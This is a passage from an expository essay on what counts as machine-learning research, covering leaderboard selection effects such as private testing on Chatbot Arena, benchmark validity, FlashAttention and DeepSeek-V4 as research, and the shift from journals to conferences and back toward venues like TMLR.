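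Hardt reports more evidence that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of messy web images, trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, and found the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models. The ImageNet models were all trained on the same data, but companies train language models on much of the internet, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that data resembles the test. A worse model may score higher because it was trained on more data like the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same data relevant to the test just before testing it.

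Language-model benchmarks also often combine many tasks into one ranking, which can make the order unstable. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

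### The best of many attempts

A leaderboard can mislead even if its fixed test set has survived years of reuse, if competitors publish only their best results. Suppose the language-model team keeps its old training method and trains the model repeatedly from different random starts. The scores follow a bell curve centered on 71 with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the team reports only the highest.

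| Training runs | Average of the highest score | Chance that the highest score reaches 73 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 2% |
| 5 | 72.2 | 11% |
| 10 | 72.5 | 21% |
| 20 | 72.9 | 37% |
| 50 | 73.2 | 68% |

With 20 runs, the team can expect a best score of almost 73 without having improved anything. If it trained the model once more, the score would most likely be back near 71.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, which had become the most influential ranking of language models. Visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores, on the assumption that each score is an unbiased estimate of skill.

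According to Singh and colleagues, the organisers let a few companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by universities in that period. In a simulation, a company with weaker models overtook a stronger rival by publishing only its best version's score. The paper gives two sizes for the simulated gain, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another, so its experiment on the real leaderboard is better evidence.

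For that experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, so the first gap is about what chance would produce, while the second may be partly real. A company can fairly pick its best version, which may truly be a better model, but keeping the lucky score is an error. The organisers could avoid this by discarding the private votes and scoring the chosen version on new ones.

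Private testing also lets companies collect visitors' questions, a second advantage that new votes would not remove. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70 per cent Arena data, it won 49.9 per cent of comparisons on a similar test, up from 23.5 per cent without such data, but it improved little on other tasks.

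Many of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They first complained to the organisers in November 2024, after one of their models seemed to appear too rarely. The next month the organisers published a policy in which they promised to sample models consistently, but Singh and colleagues report that large differences continued. They want the organisers to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

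ImageNet remained useful despite similar pressure, partly because the real differences between models were so large. Its test set measured each model's accuracy to within about 0.4 points. Picking the top scorer among 1,000 equally good models would add only about 0.6 points by luck, whereas the best model beat AlexNet by 26 points. On Chatbot Arena, luck alone could move a model above four competitors.

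### What the scores measure

An honestly measured, repeatable gain can still be worthless. Kiri Wagstaff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory argued in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) that much of the field had lost contact with the problems its data came from. She reviewed 152 papers from ICML 2011. Of the 148 that contained experiments, 34 used only artificial data or datasets from the UCI repository, and just one interpreted its results in terms of the original problem.

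Wagstaff wrote that many researchers had competed to classify the irises and mushrooms in the repository, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. The value of a score also depends on the field, since an accuracy of 80 per cent may be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. She wanted researchers to measure money or lives saved, or effort reduced, and praised a system for detecting oxygen deprivation in babies before birth. It could have caught half the cases in time for doctors to intervene, with a false-alarm rate of 7.5 per cent.

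Wagstaff surveyed only one year of one conference, and work can be research without being useful. But in Stokes's terms, a researcher who raises a score on a mushroom dataset without explaining the gain or helping mushroom pickers has achieved neither understanding nor use.

Researchers treat some benchmarks as tests of much broader abilities, such as ImageNet for "visual understanding" and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, for "language understanding". But each is a limited set of examples that particular people chose for particular reasons. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021) compares such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that supposedly contains everything in the world. Psychologists call this a problem of *construct validity*: the test may not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. The rebuilt test sets do not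 answer this objection, because they show only that better ImageNet models also do better on new photographs of the same kind, not that they understand what they see.

Researchers have since tried to test validity directly. A structural test checks whether scores that supposedly reflect the same ability rise and fall together. A predictive test checks whether a score forecasts another result people care about. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applies both to benchmarks of economically useful work and finds that the two tests give conflicting results, so passing one does not establish what such a benchmark measures.

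Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of sixty language-model benchmarks in which the best models commonly scored close to the maximum. At that point, the scores are too close together even to compare good models. The usual response is to write a harder benchmark, which makes it possible to tell those models apart again but doesn't necessarily restore validity.

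### How the field narrowed

Koch and Peterson think the method let the field grow but later narrowed it. In the 1990s and 2000s, several kinds of model competed, and researchers valued more than accuracy. Many papers plotted learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data looked good. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these curves.

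After AlexNet, the surest way to a higher score was a larger neural network with more data. Koch and Peterson analysed about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks grew rapidly from 2013, while work on other methods stayed flat and its share of the growing field shrank. They call the result a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop, which is productive but risky. Researchers who need a record score to publish do best to start from the current record-holding model and change it slightly. Large companies had the data and computers to train larger networks, and little reason to look for another strategy.

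Theory also became less important. The AI researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that people in the field build systems and compare them on benchmarks: "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering." *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their paper, describes how benchmarks and large neural networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks favoured these networks, and because nobody could see how the networks worked, peers had little besides benchmarks to judge them by.

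The publication counts show that the field narrowed, but not how much benchmarks contributed. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that graphics chips and large datasets also favoured neural networks. They also say that nobody can determine whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than basic science does. Donoho's essay unintentionally supports their worry by mentioning designs that were easier to explain, needed much less computing, and could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012. Nobody had entered one, so the attention and money went to AlexNet.

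The earlier neglect of neural networks is harder to interpret. LeCun blamed it on researchers who wanted theorems. Lotfi and colleagues blame benchmarks, because support vector machines, a rival method, scored better on the tests of the late 1990s. Both may be right, since support vector machines also came with mathematical guarantees. In either case, researchers had set aside an idea that needed more data and faster computers to outperform its rivals.

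Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but also to fund and publish some work that cannot yet compete on them. One of their examples is a 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Its authors did not claim better images than existing methods produced, and one reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough. NIPS accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. A rule based purely on scores would have excluded it, but its acceptance also shows that the main conferences did not follow such a rule.

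### What a score of 73 would prove

On this view, the team has done research if its new training method really beats the old one and other people can confirm it, even without an explanation. The team must disclose how many versions it trained, because the best of 20 runs of the old method would also have scored about 73. It should then test the chosen version on questions it didn't use to make the choice. If the new training material contains more questions like those in the benchmark, the team should train both models on the same set of such questions before comparing them.

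The company would also have to share the method. The OECD lets a business keep its research secret, but on Donoho's account a secret method gives other researchers a score but nothing to build on. If the team meets these conditions, it can claim that the new method is better than the old one on questions of this kind. It should put little weight on the score of 73 itself, since a slightly harder set of questions could lower both models' scores by ten points and leave the new one ahead.

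## The view that building systems is itself research

The language-model team has also put its new model into a working product. On the third view, that may be enough to count as research, because a built system is an experiment and its behaviour is the result.

### Programs as experiments

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, argued that each new program is an experiment that "poses a question to nature". They accepted that people also build programs simply to use them, but said that basic scientists build them to discover new phenomena and to analyse familiar ones.

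Newell and Simon's example was a program that proves theorems. The number of possible proofs grows very quickly as proofs get longer, so a good program must avoid trying them all. If a new program fails at this, its builders don't need statistics from a hundred copies, because a few runs and a look at the code will reveal the flaw. That argument assumes the builders can understand the program by reading it. Newell and Simon wrote the rules in their programs themselves, whereas a neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers set by training, and reading them explains very little. Henderson and colleagues found that neural networks also need the repeated runs that Newell and Simon could do without.

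The award committee credited the two men with "demonstrations of the sufficiency" of their methods for solving interesting problems. A working system proves that its parts, taken together, are sufficient for the job. Finding out whether any one part is necessary requires an ablation.

Frederick Brooks, who founded the computer science department at Chapel Hill in North Carolina, defended building on different grounds. Brooks (1996), in *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II*, argued that his discipline was engineering and that calling it a science had been a mistake. A scientist "builds in order to study", he wrote, while an engineer "studies in order to build". He thought of computer scientists as toolsmiths, who succeed only if the people using their tools succeed, and he saw no merit in novelty for its own sake. (Elon Musk went further in 2025 and abolished the title of researcher at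 his company xAI.)

Brooks still thought that toolmaking led to better research. His laboratory took on problems from chemists and other outsiders, who would not let it leave out the difficult parts. An algorithm his team developed for displaying molecules later turned out to be just what they needed to display a 350,000-polygon model of part of a submarine. But about a quarter of the team's effort went into routine work for its partners, such as illustrations for a chemist's textbook, which did nothing for the research. Brooks therefore supports the builders only in part, since building can produce research but much of it is not research itself.

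In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of building AI systems that as computing becomes cheaper, general methods that can use more of it overtake programs built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in that understanding helped at first, but then progress levelled off. The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go programs followed 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves.

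People could settle this only by building both kinds of program and waiting for faster computers. But Sutton chose his four examples with hindsight, and even the modern vision systems he cites keep some built-in structure. His lesson is also awkward for builders, because if computation explains a system's success, its designers may have contributed less than its hardware.

### FlashAttention

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presented a program of the same name as research, though the work sounds like engineering. The program performs an existing calculation faster without changing the result.

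Most language models are Transformers, neural networks built around a calculation called *attention*. A Transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it scores how relevant every other token is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average information from all the tokens:

S = QKᵀ,  P = softmax(S),  O = PV

Q, K and V are tables of numbers with one row per token. S contains the scores, P the weights and O the output. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that row. For N tokens, S and P each have N × N entries. With 8,192 tokens, each has 67 million entries and takes up 134 MB at two bytes per entry. A model repeats this calculation in each of its many attention "heads".

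Dao and colleagues used Nvidia's A100 graphics chip, which has at least 40 GB of main memory. Each of its 108 processors also has 192 KB of on-chip memory, which is about ten times as fast. The score matrix S is roughly 700 times the size of one processor's on-chip memory, so standard programs write S to main memory, read it back to calculate P, write P, and read P back to calculate O. For one head, this moves more than 500 MB.

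FlashAttention works through the matrix in small blocks that fit on the chip. The difficulty is that softmax needs the total of a whole row, which the program doesn't know until it reaches the last block. It therefore keeps three things for each row: the highest score so far (m), the running total (ℓ) and a provisional output (O). When a new block arrives with highest score m_b, total ℓ_b and weighted sum of values A_b, the program updates them:

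m′ = max(m, m_b)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + e^(m_b − m′) ℓ_b

O′ = [e^(m − m′) ℓ O + e^(m_b − m′) A_b] / ℓ′

Suppose a token's scores for four tokens are 1, 2, 3 and 0, their values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each block holds two tokens. In the first block, the program subtracts the highest score, 2, from each score and adds up the exponentials, which gives a total of e⁻¹ + 1 = 1.37 and a provisional output of 17.3. The second block contains a higher score, 3, so the program multiplies the old contributions by e⁻¹ before adding the new ones. The total becomes 1.55 and the output 26.2, the same as if the program had processed all four tokens at once, but it never writes the full matrix of scores to main memory.

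Training uses the attention weights a second time, to work out how to adjust the model. FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them, so it does more arithmetic than the standard method but takes far less time. Dao and colleagues measured this on GPT-2 with sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
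| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Dao and colleagues describe both of their techniques, working in blocks and recalculating, as well established, and they started from somebody else's code. The paper's first contribution beyond the code is a diagnosis of why attention was slow. Earlier researchers had tried to speed it up by approximating it, which reduced the arithmetic but often saved no time. Dao and colleagues argued that the bottleneck was memory traffic, and tested this by changing the block size. Larger blocks reduced traffic, and the running time fell with it until the block size reached 256, after which other factors such as arithmetic set the limit.

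The paper also contains theorems. For a sequence of N tokens, with d numbers per token in each head and on-chip memory that holds M numbers, standard attention needs on the order of Nd + N² memory accesses and FlashAttention N²d²/M. With d = 64 and room for 50,000 numbers, d²/M is about 1/12. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can do fundamentally better for every size of on-chip memory, but left open whether one could for some sizes. Without needing to run the code, Saha and Ye (2024) showed in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?* that FlashAttention is optimal, up to a constant factor, whenever M is at least d², and found a better algorithm for smaller memories.

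Other researchers have treated FlashAttention as research. The paper by Dao and colleagues went through peer review and has more than 1,700 citations in Scopus. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes the FlashAttention family as "a shift in perspective". The program also won the first of Stanford's *Open Source Software Prize* awards, which honour software development as scholarly work. Researchers have also studied the program itself, much as Newell and Simon would have expected. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses FlashAttention to explain why training with less precise numbers fails.

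### Findings and routine work in DeepSeek-V4

Whole language models are harder to judge, because their builders combine many changes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Both can process a million tokens at once, thanks largely to a new form of attention. Some layers merge the stored information on every four tokens into one entry and use only the most relevant entries, while others merge 128 tokens at a time and use all the entries. This method has a measurable benefit. At a million tokens, the larger model needs an estimated 27 per cent of its predecessor's computation per token and 10 per cent of its memory for stored entries.

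The clearest finding concerns the connections between layers. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its result to a single stream of numbers that runs through the whole network. An earlier design, hyper-connections, used several parallel streams and mixed them at every layer, which improved performance but made training unstable. *mHC* (2025), the paper behind DeepSeek's version, traces the instability to mixing that can amplify the signal. If each of 60 layers amplified it by 10 per cent, it would grow about 300-fold. Its remedy is to use only mixing weights that are never negative and add up to 1 in every row and column, so each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones.

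This explanation predicts that training will become more stable, and it did in a model with 27 billion parameters. The work has also been useful to others. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applies the method to adapting existing models, and *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) tries to overcome the method's limits.

Two other discoveries are more like the language-model team's. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4 contains hundreds of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. During training the error sometimes jumped, and DeepSeek linked the jumps to extreme values in these layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. It found two remedies that worked. One is to choose the experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This adds about 20 per cent to training time, but the system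 does it only for a while after a jump. The other is to cap the extreme values. DeepSeek says the principles behind these remedies "remain insufficiently understood", and it published the remedies so that others could investigate.

Much of the rest is routine engineering. For example, DeepSeek stores intermediate results on disk so that requests that begin with the same text can reuse them. It describes three ways to store one type of result and chooses whichever suits the situation. This is useful, but it is mostly a familiar tradeoff between disk space and recalculation.

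### Knowledge that outlasts the system

Critics object that much building teaches nothing that applies to other systems. *Toolsmithism and Science* (1995), a letter about Brooks's lecture, complained that designs too often count as contributions just because they are new. Dao and colleagues themselves warned that their code might not transfer to other types of chip.

Later work on attention helps separate findings about one chip from ideas that may apply to others. Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply matrices so quickly that attention is now limited by the exponentials in softmax and by traffic within the chip. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), FlashAttention-4 was redesigned for these conditions. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, then improved performance on one Blackwell chip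 by a further 7.3 per cent, averaged over 24 test cases. That result is little evidence of how much other chips would gain. But part of the improvement came from replacing the running maximum with a fixed number, so that the program no longer has to keep correcting earlier results. Other programmers could try the same idea elsewhere.

*Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) deals with AMD's CDNA chips. On these chips, two groups of threads can still take turns as they do in FlashAttention-3, with one multiplying matrices while the other calculates softmax. FlashAttention-3 also reserves some threads just for loading data, but this is wasteful on CDNA because those threads would occupy a full share of the fastest memory without doing any arithmetic.

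Builders answer that code goes out of date, but the reasons it was fast can remain useful. I/O analysis and a fixed maximum are lessons of this kind, unlike a 7.3 per cent gain. The objection therefore applies to much system building, but not to work whose builders identify what others can reuse.

### Gains from scale

The source of a large system's gains is harder to identify. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with its predecessor's 37 billion, yet it did better on most benchmarks before the final stages of training. DeepSeek credits the design, the data and the training together. It also admits that keeping many tricks from preliminary tests to reduce risk made the design complicated, and it plans to find out later which parts are essential.

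Ablations on small models take less compute but can give misleading results. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important improvements on small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the gains from each improvement predicted a factor of 21.7, but using all the improvements together gave 7.9.

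Gundlach and colleagues concluded that most of the progress came from improvements whose benefits grow with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their estimates for large models are extrapolations.

Other gains shrink as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, whose inventors had claimed they were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the usual one. After careful tuning, the best were 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. DeepSeek used one of these optimizers, Muon, for V4 and credits it with faster and more stable training.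 These results cannot show whether that is true of V4, which is more than a thousand times larger than the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

Builders can reply that this is a reason to build large systems, since nobody can learn how a method behaves at scale without trying it. They can also argue that DeepSeek-V4 shows its combination of methods is enough to handle a million tokens much more efficiently, whichever of them mattered most. Both replies are sound, but neither justifies crediting a particular method with the gain.

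### Checking without the hardware

Few people can repeat such an experiment. DeepSeek trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, and that model has about 55,000 times as many parameters as the largest one Gundlach and colleagues trained.

Builders answer this objection by releasing their work. Dao and colleagues published their code, so anyone with a suitable graphics chip can time FlashAttention against the standard method. DeepSeek released its models' *weights*, the parameters that training produced. Outsiders can use these to repeat the benchmarks, measure the memory savings and look inside the model, as Newell and Simon recommended. These checks still require expensive equipment. At half a byte per parameter, the larger model would fill the memory of ten 80 GB chips, and the smaller one would need two.

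But outsiders can't tell from the weights whether the older copy of the parameters stopped the error from jumping, because weights don't record what happened during training. To check, they would have to train a similar model with and without the remedy, and a smaller model might never have the problem. Newell and Simon compared computer science with astronomy, where nobody can rerun the events either. Astronomers can still point another telescope at the same star, and outsiders can similarly examine a finished model if its weights are released. They can't do this when a company publishes neither its methods nor its weights.

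### The team's working product

On this view, the language-model team's product is an experiment, but running an experiment is only part of research. Newell and Simon would want the team to look inside the model and relate the changes the team made to how the model behaves. Brooks would call the work engineering and ask whether customers get better answers, which a benchmark score of 73 does not measure.

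The closest precedent is DeepSeek's pair of remedies, which also worked for unknown reasons. The team has contributed a finding, even without an explanation, if it describes its training method precisely enough for other builders to try and reports whether the gain holds at several model sizes. If it releases only the weights, others can confirm the score but not that the new training method produced it. If it releases only the product, they learn at most that some method can reach a score of 73.

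## The view that research is what peers have accepted for publication

Suppose the language-model team explains its two-point gain, reproduces it several times and ships the new model. On the fourth view, this work counts as research only once other researchers have accepted a paper about it for publication. Few people would defend this as a strict definition, but universities come close to applying it when they decide whom to hire and promote. In machine learning, the papers they count are mostly conference papers.

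### How the conference paper became the unit of credit

In most sciences, a paper counts once a journal has published it, and conferences are for discussion. Computer scientists came to rely on conferences for publication instead in the early 1980s. This hurt some of them when they came up for tenure, the permanent post American universities grant after a trial of several years, because tenure committees looked for journal articles and found few.

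In 1999 the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computer science departments and laboratories, told universities to change how they evaluated computer scientists and engineers for promotion and tenure. Its memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, by David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman, explained why experimental researchers preferred conferences to journals. A conference paper appeared in about seven months, while a journal article took one to two years. Researchers also presented their conference papers to their peers, and four or five reviewers read each paper, compared with two or three at a journal. The only drawbacks the memo conceded were that conference papers had to be short and that authors had little time to polish them.

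Patterson, Snyder and Ullman did not want committees to count conference papers in place of journal articles, though. They regarded any publication as indirect evidence of a researcher's influence, "useful, but not definitive". They wanted committees to ask knowledgeable colleagues, including people in industry, about the work itself, and to treat the software or the chip as evidence too. They also adopted Brooks's point that anybody can make something new in a field that studies man-made things, so a researcher has to show that it is better. In their opinion, the contribution was the idea that made it better. Developers at IBM and Microsoft wrote popular programs every day without contributing such an idea.

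Universities seem to have followed the advice about conferences more closely than the advice about counting. In 2009 Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote that departments judging a job candidate look first at how many conference papers the candidate has and at which conferences. Some senior computer scientists already wanted to undo the change. Moshe Vardi, the editor of the field's main magazine, began the argument that May with *Conferences vs. Journals in Computing Research*. He knew of no other science that published mainly at conferences, and he compared his colleagues to a drunk driver who thinks all the other cars are on the wrong side of the road. He thought conference reviewers worked under too much pressure to referee carefully. Journals were supposed to check the papers properly afterwards, but authors sent them only a small fraction. Conferences were also no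 longer fast by comparison, since physicists posted preprints at once and the journal *Science* typically decided on a paper within two months.

Fortnow replied in August in the same magazine, Communications of the ACM, with *Time for Computer Science to Grow Up*. He argued that conferences now existed mainly to rate people, which had damaged their older purpose of bringing a field together. Most researchers could not afford to attend a meeting where they had no paper. Committees that decided by consensus tended to choose safe papers. Authors submitted at the deadline whether or not the work was ready, and some divided it into the smallest pieces that a conference would accept. Fortnow wanted conferences to let people present every reasonable paper, to stop publishing proceedings and to leave the rating to journals.

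He also asked the CRA to replace its advice, but it has not. In *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) restated the CRA's position that conferences are the primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals". They also asked universities to credit software, datasets and benchmarks.

### JMLR, ICLR and TMLR

Machine-learning researchers also set up new places to publish. Their first dispute was about access. In 2000 the leading journal was *Machine Learning*, where Langley had published his editorial. Its publisher, Kluwer, charged institutions $1,050 a year, and articles could take up to a year to appear in print. Leslie Kaelbling of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded a free online rival, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). In October 2001 forty members of the old journal's editorial board resigned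 to support it. Jordan (2001) circulated their letter in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. Sutton, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed.

Shai Ben-David, an editor who stayed behind, argued for print in a *Boston Globe* article that JMLR reproduces in its history. He said that a paper journal can publish only so many articles, while the editors of an online one will always be tempted to accept more. But JMLR became more selective, accepting 33 per cent of submissions in 2007 and 17 per cent by 2021, according to *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR* (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022).

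LeCun and Bengio then tried to reform the conference itself. In *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, LeCun had proposed that authors put papers in an open repository and that groups of reviewers choose which ones to assess, as in a market. He and Bengio created ICLR in 2012, according to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016), and its organisers put part of this proposal into practice. Authors posted their papers on arXiv before submitting them to the 2013 conference. The organisers published anonymous reviews, anyone could add a signed comment, and authors could revise as often as they liked before the committee chose what to present. ICLR's *Publication Model* said the purpose was to separate the distribution of a paper from its evaluation. The organisers complained that highly selective conferences favour "incremental tweaks on well-established methods". ICLR still publishes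 its reviews, but it has grown into a selective conference itself, with more than 19,000 submissions in 2026.

By 2020 Bengio, who had helped to run both NeurIPS and ICLR, thought the whole publication system needed rethinking. His own group faced a deadline roughly every two months, and students would come to him two months before one to ask for an idea they could finish in time. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, he also wrote that rejected papers are sent to the next conference, where they get new reviewers, and that most eventually get a favourable set. He proposed that authors submit to a fast journal whenever they are ready. Conferences would then pick the papers they liked best from those the journal had accepted, even if the work was a year or two old.

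A journal of roughly that kind, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), opened in March 2022 and takes short papers throughout the year (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, 2022, *TMLR is now accepting submissions*). Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, acceptance depends on whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether at least some readers would want to know the findings. A modest contribution is enough. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers may not reject a paper because its method isn't novel or sets no benchmark record. Editors can later give certificates to the papers they consider important. They can also retract a paper whose findings turn out to be wrong, a power that Schaeffer and colleagues found missing at the large conferences.

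Bengio's plan has since come true on a small scale. NeurIPS is including 88 journal papers in its December 2026 conference, 64 from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*.

### Journal and conference, limit by limit

The table compares the NeurIPS main track with JMLR and TMLR. The JMLR figures come from Pedregosa and colleagues and from JMLR's *Information for Authors*. Most of the TMLR figures come from the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024).

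| | NeurIPS main track | JMLR | TMLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | None | None | None, and no issues |
| Submission | One deadline a year | Any time | Any time, apart from pauses |
| Revision before the decision | A written reply only | Minor changes, or an invitation to resubmit after major ones | Authors can revise the paper during the discussion |
| Length | 9 pages, plus references and appendices | No limit, but over 35 pages takes longer and over 50 needs a justification | 12 pages for regular papers; longer ones take more time |
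| Papers | 5,290 accepted (2025) | 290 published (2021) | About 908 published (2024) |
| Median time | 126 days to a decision (2024) | 187 days to the first reviews (2021) | 97 days to a decision for short papers (2024) |

None of the three still has Ben-David's strict limit on the number of papers. JMLR's website did reach its storage quota of 20 gigabytes in May 2013, and nobody could submit a paper until the quota was raised. In 2022 the entire site took up 49 gigabytes, which would have cost about $100 a month to store commercially.

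The number of people willing to judge papers now limits these venues. JMLR's action editors, who do much the same job as area chairs, each handled an average of 4.5 submissions in 2010 and 11.7 in 2020. NeurIPS had 1,663 area chairs for its 21,575 submissions in 2025, or about 13 each, all to be handled in the same few months. A journal can spread the work over the year and turn papers away when its reviewers are busy. At its launch TMLR had enough editors and reviewers for 150 submissions a month, and Hadsell and colleagues said they would stop taking papers for a while rather than give anyone more than their quota. TMLR's *News* records a five-week pause over the winter of 2025–26.

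The rule on revision probably matters most to authors. If a paper is missing an ablation, NeurIPS authors can only describe it in their reply. If the paper is then rejected, they have to submit it elsewhere, usually to reviewers who don't know what the first ones asked for. TMLR authors can add the ablation to the paper and show it to the same reviewers.

This kind of exchange used to mean a longer wait for authors, and at JMLR it still does. But TMLR decides on short papers about a month sooner than NeurIPS, so conferences have lost the speed advantage that the CRA described in 1999, at least over a journal designed to be quick. The CRA's point about the number of reviewers no longer holds either, because TMLR assigns at least three and ICLR papers received an average of about four reviews in 2026. Conferences still have the advantages of audience and prestige.

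### Proceedings that grow with the submissions

NeurIPS accepted 90 papers in 1987. The next table shows the conference's growth, using counts from Paper Copilot and, for 2025, figures from the program chairs.

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | not listed | 90 | not listed |
| 1996 | not listed | 152 | not listed |
| 2005 | 822 | 207 | 25.2 |
| 2015 | 1,838 | 403 | 21.9 |
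| 2020 | 9,467 | 1,899 | 20.1 |
| 2024 | 15,671 | 4,035 | 25.7 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5 |

For a time the organisers seem to have aimed to accept a fixed number of papers. They accepted between 150 and 152 every year from 1995 to 2000, and about 200 a year from 2001 to 2005, although submissions were rising. Later they let the number grow, and the acceptance rate stayed between 20 and 27 per cent. If they had accepted only 403 papers in 2025, as they did in 2015, the acceptance rate would have been below 2 per cent.

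A steady acceptance rate could mean that the average quality of submissions has hardly changed in twenty years. It could also mean that reviewers and area chairs expect to accept about a quarter of submissions, so that whether a paper gets in depends partly on the others submitted that year. The counts fit either explanation. If the second is right, acceptance shows that a paper was ranked above most of the others, not that it met a fixed standard for research.

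In 2025 some researchers complained that NeurIPS had rejected papers that met its standard because it lacked the room to present them. The program chairs replied that they had to consider space and had discussed it openly with the senior area chairs. But they wrote that the final number of papers was "comfortably lower" than the venue could hold, and that space had played a negligible role compared with scientific merit. This answers the charge that they ran out of room at the end, but senior area chairs who knew about the limit may still have been stricter from the start. Only the program chairs could settle that, by publishing what they asked for and how recommendations changed afterwards.

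The conference has meanwhile expanded to three sites for the first time, according to the October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026). The main event will start in Sydney on 6 December, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. Organisers have placed 48 of the 102 workshops in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta.

### What an acceptance rate divides by

Universities often use the acceptance rate as a sign of prestige, and the CRA's 2025 guidance gives "less than 20%" as an example of how competitive conferences are. The rate depends heavily on which papers go into the denominator. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and accepted 5,355. It rejected another 8,408, while authors withdrew 5,042 and the organisers rejected 779 without full review. (These numbers add up to 59 more than the total, so a few papers must appear twice.)

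accepted ÷ valid submissions = 5,355 ÷ 19,525 = 27.4%

accepted ÷ papers with a decision = 5,355 ÷ 13,763 = 38.9%

ICLR's organisers reported the lower figure, but worded it as if it were the share of decisions that were acceptances. The lower figure is the better guide to a new submission's chances, because many people withdraw after bad reviews to avoid a rejection. The higher figure is the share of the remaining papers that area chairs accepted.

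Journal acceptance rates also depend on which submissions are counted. Cho and colleagues calculate that TMLR accepted 69 per cent of papers in 2024 if withdrawals and desk rejections are excluded, and 51 per cent if they are included. Comparing the 69 per cent with NeurIPS's 24.5 per cent would exaggerate the difference. Even the fair comparison, 51 against 24.5, doesn't show that TMLR checks claims less carefully, because NeurIPS also rejects correct papers that its reviewers consider unimportant.

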